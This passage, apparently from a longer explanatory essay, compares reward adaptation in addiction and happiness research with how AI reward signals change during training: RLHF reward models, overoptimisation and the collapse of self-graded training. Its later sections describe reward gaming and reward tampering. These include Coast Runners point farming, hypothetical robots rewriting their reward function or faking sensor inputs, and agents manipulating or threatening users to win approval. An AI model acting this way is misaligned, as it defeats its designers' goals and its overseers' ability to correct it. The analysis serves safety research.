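Koob and Le Moal (2000) used such findings in *Drug Addiction, Dysregulation of Reward, and Allostasis* to argue that addiction resets the brain's reward system. *Allostasis* is regulation that changes the set point in response to lasting demands, as if a thermostat changed its target after a month of open windows. On this account, people who start taking a drug to feel high end up taking it to feel normal.

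A higher reward threshold could mean that the system has a new target, or that it still has the old one and can't get back to it. A system with a new target should defend it. There is some evidence that rats whose drug intake has escalated do this. When researchers change the size of each dose, these rats adjust how often they take it, which keeps their total intake about the same as before and higher than that of rats with short access.

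Ahmed and Koob (2005), in *Transition to drug addiction*, turned the theory into a mathematical model, which Levy, Levy and colleagues (2013) later extended to people in *A Computational Hypothesis for Allostasis*. In both models, the drug lowers the reward threshold, and the user takes more whenever the threshold is above a target. If the threshold is 100 without the drug and the target is 70, the drug must lower the threshold by 30. It must lower it by 50 if either the starting threshold rises to 120 or the target falls to 50, so you cannot tell from intake alone which has changed. Levy and colleagues let both change over time, but their model has 21 changing processes, and they accept that the available data may not be enough to determine its many parameters.

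*Cocaine addiction as a homeostatic reinforcement learning disorder* (Keramati, Durand and colleagues, 2017) presents a simpler model based on the homeostatic formula described earlier, in which reward is progress towards a set point. In the model, cocaine raises an internal quantity, probably related to dopamine's effect on the nucleus accumbens. Each dose also raises the set point a little, and the set point falls again during time without cocaine. In the simulations, it starts at 100 and can rise to 200.

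The table below uses the squared version of the drive. Each dose adds 10 to the internal quantity. The last column is for an ordinary meal that raises energy from 80 to 90, with a set point of 100.

| Set point for cocaine | Reward for a dose at level 80 | Reward for a dose at level 100 | Reward for the meal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 300 | −100 | 300 |
| 120 | 700 | 300 | 300 |
| 150 | 1,300 | 900 | 300 |
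| 200 | 2,300 | 1,900 | 300 |

At first the agent is indifferent between the dose and the meal. When the set point reaches 200, the dose is worth more than seven times as much, although neither the dose nor the formula has changed. A dose at level 100, which used to be a punishment, is now a large reward. In simulations by Keramati and colleagues, agents with a higher set point were also more likely to choose the drug over food.

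An apparent change of baseline can therefore change the ranking of rewards, because the set point moves for one quantity and not for the rest. The adjustment is still preset. It raises or lowers the value of cocaine and similar drugs but cannot make an agent want anything else. The result also depends on defining drive as the squared distance from the set point. If drive were the plain distance, a dose at level 80 would yield a reward of 10 in every row.

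In the model, the length of access matters because the set point needs time to recover between sessions. After one hour of cocaine, the remaining 23 hours are enough for it to recover, but after six hours, the remaining 18 are not. In the simulations, the set point's shift and recovery balance at three hours of access, so Keramati and colleagues predict that three hours a day would keep an escalated rat at its high level without causing escalation in a new one.

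They also cut the cocaine dose for 21 rats from 1 milligram to 0.125 milligrams halfway through a session. If rats keep the drug's effect close to a target, the first small dose should leave them well short of it, and they should take several more in quick succession. The rats did take their next doses faster than later ones. This is evidence that rats regulate their cocaine level around a target, though it does not show that the target moves.

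The weakest part of the theory is its account of how drug use begins. According to the theory, an animal already at its set point would get no reward from cocaine. Since most laboratory rats will learn to take cocaine, the theory has to assume that most of them have a deficit beforehand. Keramati and colleagues suggest that living in a bare cage causes this deficit, and cite the Rat Park experiment, in which rats in a large, varied colony drank much less morphine than rats living alone. But they acknowledge that the only measure of the deficit is how much drug the animal takes, so for now there is no independent way to check which animals have one.

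### What brain scans show about dopamine receptors

Positron emission tomography can measure dopamine D2 receptors in living people. Researchers inject a radioactive substance that attaches to these receptors and record how much of it stays in the striatum. People with cocaine addiction usually retain less of the substance there than others do. Dopamine competes for the same receptors, so a weak signal can mean fewer receptors or more dopamine. Keramati and colleagues report lower D2 levels in monkeys after long cocaine use, but no consistent change in the nucleus accumbens of rats whose intake had escalated.

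Low D2 receptor levels could also precede drug use. In 1999 Nora Volkow and colleagues gave people the stimulant methylphenidate and found that those with fewer available D2 receptors enjoyed it more. The participants were 23 healthy men with no history of drug abuse, not addicts as Keramati and colleagues describe them, so drug use cannot have lowered their receptor levels.

The clearest evidence comes from studies of monkeys, because researchers can scan them before they have ever had cocaine. In 2006 Michael Nader and colleagues found that monkeys with initially lower D2 receptor levels later took more cocaine. Within a week of starting the drug, the monkeys' D2 levels had fallen by 15 to 20 per cent, and in some animals they were still low after a year without it. So low D2 levels are partly a cause and partly an effect of cocaine use. In an earlier experiment from the same laboratory,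 monkeys were moved from single cages into groups. D2 levels rose in those that became dominant, and these animals were less inclined to take cocaine.

These scans do not establish that reward itself has changed. Keramati and colleagues treat a low D2 level as a high set point, but they assume this link rather than measure it. D2 receptors in the striatum receive the dopamine signal and do not compute it. Suppose that losing receptors halved the effect of each prediction error. In the first section's example of the bell and the juice, the animal would learn more slowly, reaching a prediction of 6.8 instead of 9.4 after four squirts, but its prediction would still approach 10. If the reward itself had halved, the prediction would approach 5. A scan cannot distinguish these two cases, but a long enough learning experiment could.

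### Lottery winners and accident victims

The most famous evidence for hedonic adaptation is a small study by Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman (1978), *Lottery winners and accident victims*. They interviewed 22 people who had won at least $50,000 in the Illinois State Lottery, 22 neighbours who had not, and 29 people paralysed in accidents. On a scale from 0 to 5, the winners rated their present happiness at 4.00, the neighbours at 3.82 and the accident victims at 2.96. The winners also took less pleasure in everyday things than the neighbours did.

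The accident victims were clearly less happy than the others, although people often retell this study as proof that neither fortune nor disaster has any lasting effect. With 22 people in each group, the study could reliably detect only a very large difference between winners and neighbours, about 0.85 standard deviations or more. Nearly half of the winners the researchers approached did not take part, according to the World Database of Happiness entry *Study Brickman et al. (1978)*. The researchers also interviewed everybody only once, so they could not observe anyone adapting.

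Panel studies, which question the same people every year, can do that. Richard Lucas and colleagues used a survey that followed more than 24,000 Germans for 15 years. People who married became more satisfied with their lives around the time of the wedding and, on average, returned to their earlier level within a few years. People who lost their jobs recovered only partly, even after they found work again. In a later study, Lucas followed 679 Germans from about seven years before they became disabled to about seven years after. Their satisfaction fell sharply and hardly recovered.

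Large studies of lottery winners also contradict the popular story. In 2020 Erik Lindqvist and colleagues reported a survey of more than 3,000 Swedish lottery players, 5 to 22 years after the draw. Winners of large prizes were more satisfied with their lives than comparable players, and the effect showed no sign of fading. The effects on happiness and mental health were much smaller. Replication Index (2026) argues that a general theory of adaptation cannot explain why some people, such as contented couples, stay happy for decades, and that the important question is which changes last.

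If a single baseline followed a person's recent experience, the effects of all events should fade at about the same rate, but they don't. Perhaps some rewards adapt and others don't, which would change their ranking. But events also differ in how long they keep affecting daily life. A disability can cause pain and inconvenience every day, whereas many of the pleasures of a wedding are over in a week.

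A few researchers think that adaptation changes preferences. *How Stress Can Change Our Deepest Preferences* models an agent that, under stress, may switch to a different set of goals and come to accept conditions it once tried to escape. It would be calmer because it wanted something else. This is only a simulation, but it shows that a return to calm is compatible with a change in the agent's goals.

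### Why a dissatisfied agent may learn faster

Adaptation looks like a defect if the purpose of reward is to make animals happy. Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, suggest that it helps them learn. They distinguish an objective reward, which is what the designer or evolution wants the agent to collect, from a subjective reward, which the agent learns from. Their subjective reward is

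f = w₁r + w₂(r − Q) + w₃(r − ρ)

where r is the objective reward, Q is the value the agent has learned to expect from the action, and ρ is an aspiration level that the designer sets. The three weights determine how much the agent cares about the reward itself, about how it compares with expectations, and about how it compares with its aspirations. The second term produces habituation, since a reward that the agent fully expects adds nothing.

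Agents with different weights searched a grid of 49 squares, one of which held food. An agent that found the food could stay there and earn 1 point per step. Over 2,500 steps, an agent that learned only from r averaged 1,322 points, and one that learned only from comparison with an aspiration of 0.9 averaged 2,097. The first agent gets 0 from every empty square, so it wanders and often returns to squares it has already searched. For the second, an empty square falls short of the aspiration and counts as −0.9, so it moves on to squares it has not tried yet.

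Low satisfaction also helps when the world changes. When the food moved every 1,250 steps, the ordinary agent collected 840 points in 5,000 steps, while an agent that used both expectations and aspirations collected 2,846. The ordinary agent had learned to value the old food square so highly that it stayed there long after the food had gone.

Too much comparison does harm. In a larger grid, where eating sent the agent back to the start, an agent with only the aspiration term gradually learned to value the starting squares so little that it avoided the food, sometimes taking three steps to reach it when one would do. Adding the expectation term corrected this. In another task, in which the rewards for ten options kept drifting, the agent that earned the most had an aspiration level that never stopped rising, and its subjective reward steadily fell.

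These results show that habituation can be useful, but not that evolution produced it for this reason. Dubey and colleagues searched for the aspiration level that worked best in each environment, whereas an animal would have to find its own. In a simpler task with ten fixed options, a standard algorithm that tracks its uncertainty did better than the dissatisfied agents without an aspiration level.

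The two terms have different effects on what the agent prefers. Subtracting ρ at every step changes only the baseline. In a task without an end, it leaves the best policy as it was, although an agent that is still learning may go badly wrong on the way. The expectation term does more. Set w₁ and w₂ to 1 and 0, or to 0 and 1, and work out where learning comes to rest:

| Weights | Value at which learning stops |
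|---|---|
| Reward only | Q = r + γQ(next) |
| Expectation only | Q = r/2 + (γ/2)Q(next) |

The second agent gets half the reward at each step, which does not affect its choices, but its discount factor is also half the first agent's. Suppose both agents can have 1 point now or 3 points two steps later, with γ at 0.99 for the first agent. The first agent values these options at 1 and 2.94, so it waits. The second values them at 0.5 and 0.37, so it takes the 1 point now. Both agents still prefer 3 points to 1 when either is available immediately, so this kind of habituation changes how an agent ranks plans without changing how it ranks rewards.

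### What a happiness score leaves open

Dubey and colleagues treat an agent's happiness as its subjective reward, which they acknowledge is a simplification. In people, reported happiness may follow prediction errors instead. In 2014 Robb Rutledge and colleagues asked people how happy they were while they gambled for small sums, then repeated the experiment with more than 18,000 people playing on their phones. Happiness depended on players' recent expectations and how the results compared with them, not on total winnings. If happiness works the same way outside the experiment, a pay rise will stop making people happier once they expect it, even if each month's pay is as rewarding as ever. Similarly, the juice in the first section stopped producing a prediction error once the animal had learned that the bell predicted it.

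People may also change how they use the scale. Someone who has spent a year in hospital may give an ordinary day 8 out of 10 when they would once have given it 6. The day might feel better than it used to, or they might now reserve low scores for worse days. A happiness score is also a single number for a whole life, so it cannot show whether a person's preferences have stayed in the same order.

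People who have adapted to a condition may still strongly prefer to be without it, and their choices can reveal this even when their reported happiness does not. In 2006 Dylan Smith and colleagues studied people with a colostomy, an opening in the abdomen through which the bowel empties into a bag, and people who had since had theirs reversed. The two groups reported similar levels of happiness, which suggests almost complete adaptation. Yet those who still had a colostomy said they would give up about 15 per cent of their remaining years to be rid of it.

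## Are the reward signals of AI systems fixed during learning?

In some AI systems the reward function never changes during training, while in others it changes after every batch of examples. Engineers can see where a system's reward comes from by reading the program that trains it, whereas neuroscientists have to infer an animal's reward from its behaviour and the activity of its neurons.

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, show the whole range. They first learn to predict text, and most then go through reinforcement learning. The model is the policy, each answer is an action, and a score for the answer is the reward. That score commonly comes from one of four sources:

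| Source of reward | What stays fixed | What learns | Does the policy's behaviour affect the reward function? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, such as an answer checker | The whole reward function | The policy | No |
| A frozen reward model | The reward model, once trained | The policy | No, but it affects which answers the reward model has to score |
| A reward model retrained on new human choices | The retraining rule | The policy and the reward model | Yes, because people judge the answers it produces |
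| The model's own grading | The grading rule | The policy, which is also the grader | Yes, directly |

### A reward written as code

A program that trains a model on mathematics can compare each final answer with the correct one and award 1 point for a match and 0 otherwise. Nothing the model learns changes that comparison. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) describes how the theorem-proving system AlphaProof started from about 100,000 formal proofs and then generated 100 million more by working with a program that checks such proofs.

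*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) argues that a program that checks arithmetic, runs code or verifies a proof stays equally reliable however sophisticated the model's answers become. This is true of whatever the program checks, but the program may not check everything that matters. For example, a comparison of final answers gives full marks to a lucky guess, and software tests can miss a fault.

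The learning signal changes even when the reward doesn't. Many training programs have the model answer the same problem several times, subtract the average reward from each answer's reward, and divide by the standard deviation. A right answer always earns a reward of 1, but its learning signal is 2.65 if one answer in eight is right, 0.38 if seven are, and 0 if all eight are. The signal fades because the reward becomes expected, which is also why the dopamine response to juice fades once a bell predicts it.

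Engineers sometimes change coded rewards between training runs. In the boat-racing game Coast Runners, an agent accumulated points by spinning in circles instead of following the course. According to Byrnes in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, engineers usually respond to such behaviour by switching the agent off, editing the reward function or the game, and training again. An agent's behaviour can therefore affect its successors' reward function, but only through a person who decides what to change.

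### A frozen reward model

No simple program can check whether a summary is good, so engineers often train a reward model on people's choices. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. The reward model learns to give each answer a score, R, so that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R_A − R_B))

If a reward model gives answer A a score of 2 and answer B a score of 1, the predicted chance that a person will choose A is 73 per cent. After training the reward model, engineers freeze it and train the policy to produce answers that score highly.

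A frozen reward model can fail without changing at all. Suppose that people compared answers of between 50 and 150 words and preferred the longer ones. The reward model might learn to give one point for every ten words. In this invented example, the last column is what people would really think of each answer:

| Length in words | Reward model's score | Score people would give |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 5 |
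| 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 150 | 15 | 15 |
| 300 | 30 | 12 |
| 600 | 60 | 2 |

The reward model is perfectly accurate on its training data. But it gives more reward for every extra word, so the policy's answers grow longer than any the reward model was trained on. People would dislike the policy's 600-word answer, but it gets four times the reward of a 150-word one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls this the reward-model generalization gap, the difference between how well the reward model predicts people's preferences on its training data and on the answers the policy has learned to give.

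Measuring the gap with people would be slow and expensive, so researchers often use a much larger reward model, known as the gold model, in their place. According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), training against a fixed reward model almost always raises that model's score, but it raises the gold model's score only at first, and then performance often gets worse. A larger reward model and more human choices reduce the problem.

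*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) explains why collecting more human choices between the original policy's answers will not remove the reward model's errors on the trained policy's answers. A reward model too simple to reproduce human preferences exactly has to be inaccurate somewhere. If it learns only from the original policy's answers, it will be most accurate on those, however many there are, and the trained policy no longer gives such answers.

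Ackermann and colleagues illustrate this with an agent whose action consists of two numbers and whose true reward has many peaks and valleys. Their reward model, a tiny network with four hidden units, was accurate near the agent's starting point but less so farther away. As the agent learned, its true reward rose and then fell. After 200,000 samples, the researchers refitted the reward model to the same data, giving more weight to actions that the agent had become more likely to take. For example, if both actions in a pair had become twice as likely, that pair counted four times as much. After three rounds, the agent was close to the best possible result.

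Ackermann and colleagues then used the method to train language models to write summaries. With ordinary training, the gold model scored one small model's summaries above the reference summaries 62.9 per cent of the time. With a reward model refitted in this way, that rose to 73.6 per cent, although nobody had supplied any new choices. Part of the improvement came from a second change. RLHF normally includes a penalty for drifting away from the original policy, and the researchers measured drift from a more recent version instead. In separate single runs, ordinary training scored 59.6 per cent, changing the penalty alone gave 67.5, and the full method gave 71.7, so about two-thirds of the gain in those runs came from changing the penalty alone. The refitting was also mild. Raw weights would have let a few pairs dominate, so the researchers flattened them until a pair that had become a million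 times as likely counted at most 1.4 per cent more.

*Controllable AI* (2026) notes that a drift penalty limits how far the policy can move but does not correct a faulty reward. In the invented example, the penalty might hold the policy's outputs to 200 words, but the reward model would still give a higher score to a 600-word output.

### Frozen models that stayed accurate

A frozen reward model does not always fail. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) describes a judge that estimates the probability that an answer is correct. Researchers calibrated it on answers from four language models, froze it, and used it to train a fifth. Because they had the correct answers, they could check the judge on all 25,600 answers the new model gave during training. The judge's calibration error was 0.074, which means its estimates differed from the true accuracy by about 7 percentage points on average.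 A more conventional judge built on the same model had an error of 0.141. The average reward never exceeded the true accuracy, and although the answers grew longer, the extra length did not raise their reward.

That experiment used questions with definite answers, where judging is probably easier than predicting taste. But it shows that a fixed reward does not become misleading just because the policy changes. Whether it does depends on whether what the reward model learned still holds for the new answers.

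*Unlocking the Critic* (2026) reports tests of a frozen scoring network on the answers that different policies gave as they trained. In most runs, the network's ability to rank good answers above bad ones did not measurably decline. In the one exception, its probability of ranking a good answer above a bad one fell from 0.968 to 0.932. The policy in that run had gone from finishing 36 per cent of its answers to finishing 2 per cent, which left the network scoring fragments unlike anything in its training data.

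However, the best cut-off between good and bad moved between 0.33 and 0.64 in the healthy runs, while the training program kept using 0.52. An answer that scored 0.55 might deserve a reward at one point in training and not at another. In the first section's notation, this is more like an error in the baseline, b, than in the content, c(x), because the network still ranked the answers correctly. But if a system turns scores into pass or fail, a poor baseline can still lead it to reward the wrong answers.

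A reward model that accurately reflects people's past preferences can become outdated if those preferences change. *Controllable AI* cites work that addresses this by giving older choices exponentially less weight. If the weight halved every month, a choice made three months ago would count one-eighth as much as a new one. This helps only if the model keeps receiving new choices.

### A reward model that keeps learning

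The obvious remedy for both problems is to keep asking people to judge the policy's latest answers. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulated this with a gold model in place of people. The gap between the learned reward and the gold model's reward shrank from round to round, but it shrank more slowly after about three rounds and never closed completely. Restarting the policy from its original version each round was the most robust approach, though it was less flexible than continuing from the latest version.

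In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind made the rounds much shorter. They trained a version of the Gemma language model with nine billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. The reward model began as the same network with an added part that produced a score. For each batch of 64 requests, the policy wrote 16 answers to each request, and the system submitted two of the 16 for a choice. Before the next batch, the system adjusted the reward model to fit the 64 choices, then adjusted the policy using the new reward model.

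They compared this with two slower schedules. In offline training, all the choices were among the original policy's answers, and the reward model was finished before the policy began to learn. In periodic training, the system built a new reward model and policy after every 400 batches, or 25,600 choices.

The most efficient version also chose which pairs of answers to request feedback on. Its reward model included 100 additional small networks, each of which predicted which answer would win, and the system selected the pair on which their predictions varied most. When the task was to classify a sentence as positive or negative, for example, the system could learn little from a choice between "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", but more from a choice between "positive" and "Neutral". The reward model therefore determined which of the policy's answers it would learn about.

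This version needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match offline training with 200,000. Asghari and colleagues predict that a million choices would match offline training with a billion, a thousandfold gain. This prediction is much less certain than the measured tenfold gain because it extends the offline results to 5,000 times as many choices as the researchers used.

Frequent updates can also fail. Asghari and colleagues found that earlier online methods improved for a while and then became much worse. The policy's learning signal was the predicted probability that one answer would beat another, minus a half. For example, answers with scores of 2 and 1 would get signals of about 0.23 and −0.23. Adding a small positive number to every signal prevented the decline. This resembles a change in b, since it raises the signal equally for good and bad answers.

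In this experiment, a reward model based on the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices made the choices in place of people. This model stayed fixed throughout and also judged the final policies. So the reward that trained the policy kept changing, but it was always an estimate of the same standard. This resembles Byrnes's account of the brain, in which learned Thought Assessors feed into an inborn rule.

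Real judges' preferences might change. People who see a certain style every day might come to prefer it, or a policy might learn to flatter them. The policy would then change people's preferences as well as the reward model's estimate of them, and a reward model that closely tracked people's choices would track that change too. The DeepMind experiment could not detect such a change.

### A model that grades its own answers

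A model that supplies its own reward can train without human judges or an answer key. Earlier researchers had language models answer each question many times, kept the answers that agreed with the majority, and trained the models on those for one or a few rounds. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) used the same idea in continuous reinforcement learning. A seven-billion-parameter model wrote 32 solutions to each mathematics problem. The most common final answer counted as correct, and every solution that reached it earned a reward of 1.

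At its best, this roughly doubled the model's accuracy on competition problems it had not trained on. With two of the three training sets, the model did about as well as one trained on the correct answers. On the third, a harder set of 17,398 problems called DAPO, accuracy rose for 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the reward the model gave itself rose sharply. By then it was writing almost random text followed by the same final answer to every problem, which earns the maximum reward if reward depends only on agreement. The model collapsed in a similar way on one of the easier sets when it was trained for longer.

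The same process produces the gains and the collapse. He and colleagues show that each update increases the odds of the answer that is already most common. Suppose that 40 per cent of a model's solutions reach a particular wrong answer, 35 per cent reach the right one, and each update doubles the odds of the most common answer:

| Updates | Share with the most common answer | Share with the right answer |
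|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 35% |
| 1 | 57% | 25% |
| 2 | 73% | 16% |
| 3 | 84% | 9% |
| 4 | 91% | 5% |

The average reward more than doubles while accuracy falls to 5 per cent. If the most common answer had been right, the same updates would have raised accuracy from 40 to 91 per cent. This kind of training mostly makes a model more confident in the answers it already tends to give. When He and colleagues trained a model on each of 25 problems separately, using a related reward for confidence, its answer switched between right and wrong on only three.

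They also compared five ways for a model to reward itself, and in each case performance eventually declined. The most stable settings lasted about 1,000 steps before this happened. The model failed in different ways depending on the reward. One method multiplied together the probabilities of all the words in an answer, which favours short answers. If every word has a probability of 0.9, a ten-word answer scores 0.35 and a fifty-word answer scores 0.005. The model's answers became too short under this method. Methods that rewarded average certainty led it to repeat itself, because repeated words are easy to predict.

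How long a model trains before it collapses depends largely on what it knew beforehand. With settings chosen to speed up collapse, seven models lasted 14 to 195 steps. Those that lasted longer also tended to gain more from ordinary training with correct answers.

### Why a larger problem set can be worse

He and colleagues also found that a model trained on 32 or 128 problems was still stable after 600 steps, but one trained on 512 or more collapsed. All the runs had the same number of steps and the same batch size, so extra training does not explain the collapse. In one run, the model's most common answer was wrong for almost all of 32 problems, yet the model still improved on competition problems outside the set, presumably because it became more confident on problems where its first choice was right.

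*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) proposes that a tendency affecting every answer, such as a preference for a particular number, can take over in a large problem set because the network uses the same parameters for every problem. Training makes the model surer of its answer to each problem, but with N problems, each gets only 1/N of the training, so the model takes longer to settle on separate answers as N rises. Training on any of the problems strengthens the shared tendency, so its growth does not slow down and it has more time to take over.

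For a simple case with two possible answers and three attempts at each problem, Ding's theory and simulations put the start of collapse at about

N = 2.6 / (λ²G), with G = ln(0.0962 / [p(1 − p)(2p − 1)])

where λ is how strongly the shared tendency affects each answer, and p is the initial probability of the model's preferred answer to each problem. If λ is 0.1 and p is 62 per cent, collapse begins at about 490 problems. If p is 75 per cent, it takes about 10,000. Above 79 per cent, a small shared tendency dies away however many problems there are. This would explain why He and colleagues found that less certain models collapse sooner.

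Ding tested the idea in a small network of the type used for language models. Removing the shared direction from the network prevented collapse entirely, and putting it back caused collapse again, which is strong evidence for the mechanism in that network. The theory ranked the runs correctly by risk, but its predictions of individual outcomes were only as accurate as always predicting collapse. Ding attributes part of the error to changes in the network's internal connections between problems during training.

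### What happens when the grader stops learning

Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to avoid collapse. One was to stop training when the model's accuracy peaked on a small set of problems with known answers, 1 per cent of DAPO. Another was to train only on the easiest third of the problems, which kept the model stable through three passes over the data.

The third is the most informative about fixed reward. The researchers had the original model vote on every problem once, stored the results, and used them as the correct answers throughout training. The model, the problems and the voting method were the same as before, but the grader no longer changed with the policy. Training became much more stable, and performance was comparable to training with the changing grader. Some of the stored answers were wrong, but the policy could not make them worse, and it could no longer get full reward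 by giving the same answer to every problem.

A grader that keeps learning can succeed if checking an answer is much easier than finding one. In one experiment, a model had to combine given numbers to reach a target, then judge whether its own solution worked. About 200 steps into training, its judgements became less accurate as it found wrong solutions that it accepted as correct. Its judgements later recovered, and the share of correct solutions kept rising. In a version of the model already trained to follow instructions, that share rose from just over 60 per cent to more than 80 per cent.

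The result is encouraging, but arithmetic is unusually easy to check, and the models had at most four billion parameters, far fewer than the leading systems. A model judging its own honesty in this way would have no comparably simple test.

### A reward network tuned by its user

Silver and Sutton, pioneers of reinforcement learning, propose a reward that keeps changing after an agent is in use. They argue that human judges limit what an agent can learn, because a judge who scores a plan before it is carried out may not recognise a plan better than any they know. They prefer rewards based on what happens in the world, such as exam results, profits or a patient's resting heart rate.

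No single measurement captures what a user wants, so Silver and Sutton suggest a neural network that selects and combines measurements to suit the user's goal. For somebody who wants to get fitter, the reward might be

r = w₁ × steps + w₂ × hours of sleep − w₃ × resting heart rate

The agent learns from r, while the user's reports of how satisfied they are adjust the weights. If the agent pushes the user to exhaustion, for example, the user's complaints might lower w₁ and raise w₂. Silver and Sutton describe this as optimisation at two levels, with the user's feedback at the top and the measurements below. This arrangement resembles Millidge's reward bases, with the user in the role of the hypothalamus.

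Silver and Sutton see a changing reward as a safety benefit. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI told to make paperclips uses up all the Earth's resources. They argue that signs of human concern could change such an AI's reward function before it got that far. They compare this to how people revise one another's goals when they see somebody gaming the system, and they accept that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

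Byrnes objects that an agent could game the measurements. It could raise the step count by attaching the user's fitness tracker to a paint shaker, or by forcing the user to exercise. It could also game the feedback. If its reward depends on the user's approval or apparent happiness, it can get more reward by threatening or manipulating the user than by being helpful. He also argues that if a hundred weights define the possible reward functions, and every one of those functions would make a powerful agent dangerous, a clever way of choosing among them does not help. He calls this set of options a "100-dimensional snake pit". In his view, putting a second learning algorithm inside the reward function changes how the agent will game it but does not stop the gaming.

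How well the proposal works depends largely on how capable the agent is. If a fitness app recommends too much running, the user will complain and the weights will change, as intended. Byrnes accepts that engineers can correct today's agents by trial and error, and expects this to continue for some time. His objection concerns agents that can foresee a correction and plan around it. For these, Silver and Sutton would have to show that the feedback reflects what the user really thinks and that it arrives before the agent has done anything irreversible. They do not specify how to ensure either.

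Byrnes gives examples of dangerous combinations of weights but doesn't prove that every combination is dangerous. He challenges the two researchers to write down a reward function that he can't find a way to game, and admits that he has no good plan of his own. A designer who wants to rely on user feedback should still have to answer his challenge, because the collapse of self-graded training shows that even a small model can find a useless strategy that scores perfectly. That model found its strategy through ordinary trial and error, without needing to plan or deceive.

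### Where the comparison with brains holds and where it breaks

Several of these systems have close parallels in animals. A reward model that learns from new choices is a learned part of the reward computation, like a Thought Assessor. It can end up in so many different states that its training clearly counts as open-ended learning. The stored votes in Shafayat and colleagues' experiment resemble the internal reward in Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's simulation. Both came from experience and stayed stable because they were no longer updated from it.

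An engineer can store an AI system's reward function in a file, prevent the training program from changing it, and check later that every number is the same. No experimenter can choose a set of connections in a living brain and keep them all fixed while the rest learns. Brains do seem able to make some learning hard to undo, such as a duckling's attachment to its mother, and a reader of Byrnes's essay suggests that the goals people learn sometimes become locked in.

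Freezing the reward model may still leave other parts of the reward function open to change. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) counts a judging model's instructions, the cut-off for a pass and the method of combining scores as parts of the reward function, and recommends keeping a record of every version. Lowering the cut-off in *Unlocking the Critic* from 0.52 to 0.40, for example, would change which answers earned a reward without changing the network.

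Engineers can copy AI systems, which makes it much easier to find out what has changed during learning. They can score the same thousand answers with the reward models from the first and last days of training and compare the results. They can also pair an old reward model with a new policy to see which of the two caused a change in behaviour. Neuroscientists would need something similar to settle whether cocaine alters a rat's reward or only its predictions, but they can't copy a rat, and every test gives it new experience.

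Animals may have an advantage in the variety of their rewards. Andrew Barto, another pioneer of reinforcement learning, points out in IBM's *Pioneering reinforcement learning researcher contemplates AI's future* that human reward functions come from mechanisms that evolved over millions of years. He thinks AI systems should also respond to several reward signals instead of one. If a policy learned to exploit a reward model's bias toward long answers, a separate signal for accuracy or for the reader's time might still detect the harm, as long as training did not let a high score on one signal make up for low scores on the others.

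Engineers can also undo a change, because they save copies of a model as it trains. When self-graded training collapses, they can go back to the copy from just before the decline. Early stopping relies on these copies, because nobody can be sure that accuracy has peaked until it has started to fall.

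## Would a fixed reward function stop an agent from tampering with it?

An engineer can stop the training program from changing a reward function, but the agent may still find a way to change it. The function is a program, and a capable agent may be able to reach the computer it runs on. *Reward tampering* is an agent's interference with the process that produces its reward. In *specification gaming*, by contrast, an agent earns high reward in a way the designer did not intend but leaves that process alone. The agent that spun in circles in the boat-racing game was gaming its reward, but it would have been tampering if it had edited the points counter.

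### Three targets

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) analyses two kinds of tampering. An agent can change its reward function, or it can feed the function false information about the world. The paper counts changing the function's output as part of the first kind, but this should be treated separately, because an agent could alter the recorded reward and leave the function intact.

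Take an office robot that earns 1 point for each step in which its camera shows it making coffee:

| Target | What the robot might do | Would an unchangeable function prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| The reward function | Rewrite the program so that doing nothing earns 10 points | Yes |
| The function's inputs | Tape a picture of a coffee machine over the camera | No |
| The recorded reward | Change the stored score after the program has computed it | No |

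The last column assumes that nothing can change the function. People often call a function fixed when they mean only that learning doesn't change it. An agent with access to the code can still change such a function.

False inputs can also come from a faulty sensor. Everitt and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that discovers a fault in its satellite receiver. The fault lets it appear to have reached its destination, so it stops driving. If a reward function learns from people, the agent can also interfere with their feedback. In another hypothetical case, an agent that gets wireless updates from its manufacturer designs its own update, which always gives it the maximum reward.

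Everitt and colleagues' real example of tampering with the reward function is the rat that presses a lever to stimulate its own brain until it forgets to eat. This seems closer to changing the recorded reward, because the electrode, like nicotine or cocaine, bypasses the circuits that compute reward. An inborn reward function therefore gives an animal little protection against things that bypass it.

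### A switch worth ninety points

Suppose the robot has ten steps left and earns 1 point for each step it spends making coffee. It can also spend one step pressing a switch that installs a different reward function, which gives 10 points for every step the robot does nothing.

One way to judge a plan is to add up the reward the robot will actually receive, from whichever function is in force at the time. Making coffee on all ten steps earns 10. Pressing the switch earns nothing on the first step and 10 on each of the other nine, for a total of 90. The other way is to judge the whole plan by the function the robot has now. Making coffee is still worth 10, but pressing the switch leads to no coffee and is worth 0.

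In symbols, the first robot maximises

R₁(s₁) + R₂(s₂) + … + R₁₀(s₁₀)

where s₁ is what happens at the first step, R₁ is the function in force then, and so on. At the first step, the second robot maximises

R₁(s₁) + R₁(s₂) + … + R₁(s₁₀)

Both robots start with the same reward function, and learning doesn't change it in either one. The second robot leaves the switch alone because of how it plans. Everitt and colleagues trace this design to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed it in 2007 for programs that can rewrite any part of their own code. The design would also remove the incentive for Keramati and Gutkin's agent to lower its own set point. If the agent had an energy level of 80 and judged the future by its present set point of 100, it would expect to be just as hungry after lowering the set point.

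Everitt and colleagues check such designs by drawing each agent's situation as a diagram of causes and effects. If no chain of arrows runs from the agent's actions, through the reward function, to the reward it is maximising, the agent has no reason to tamper with the function. If there is such a chain, the agent may have a reason, but the diagram cannot prove that it does.

### The price of defending a reward function

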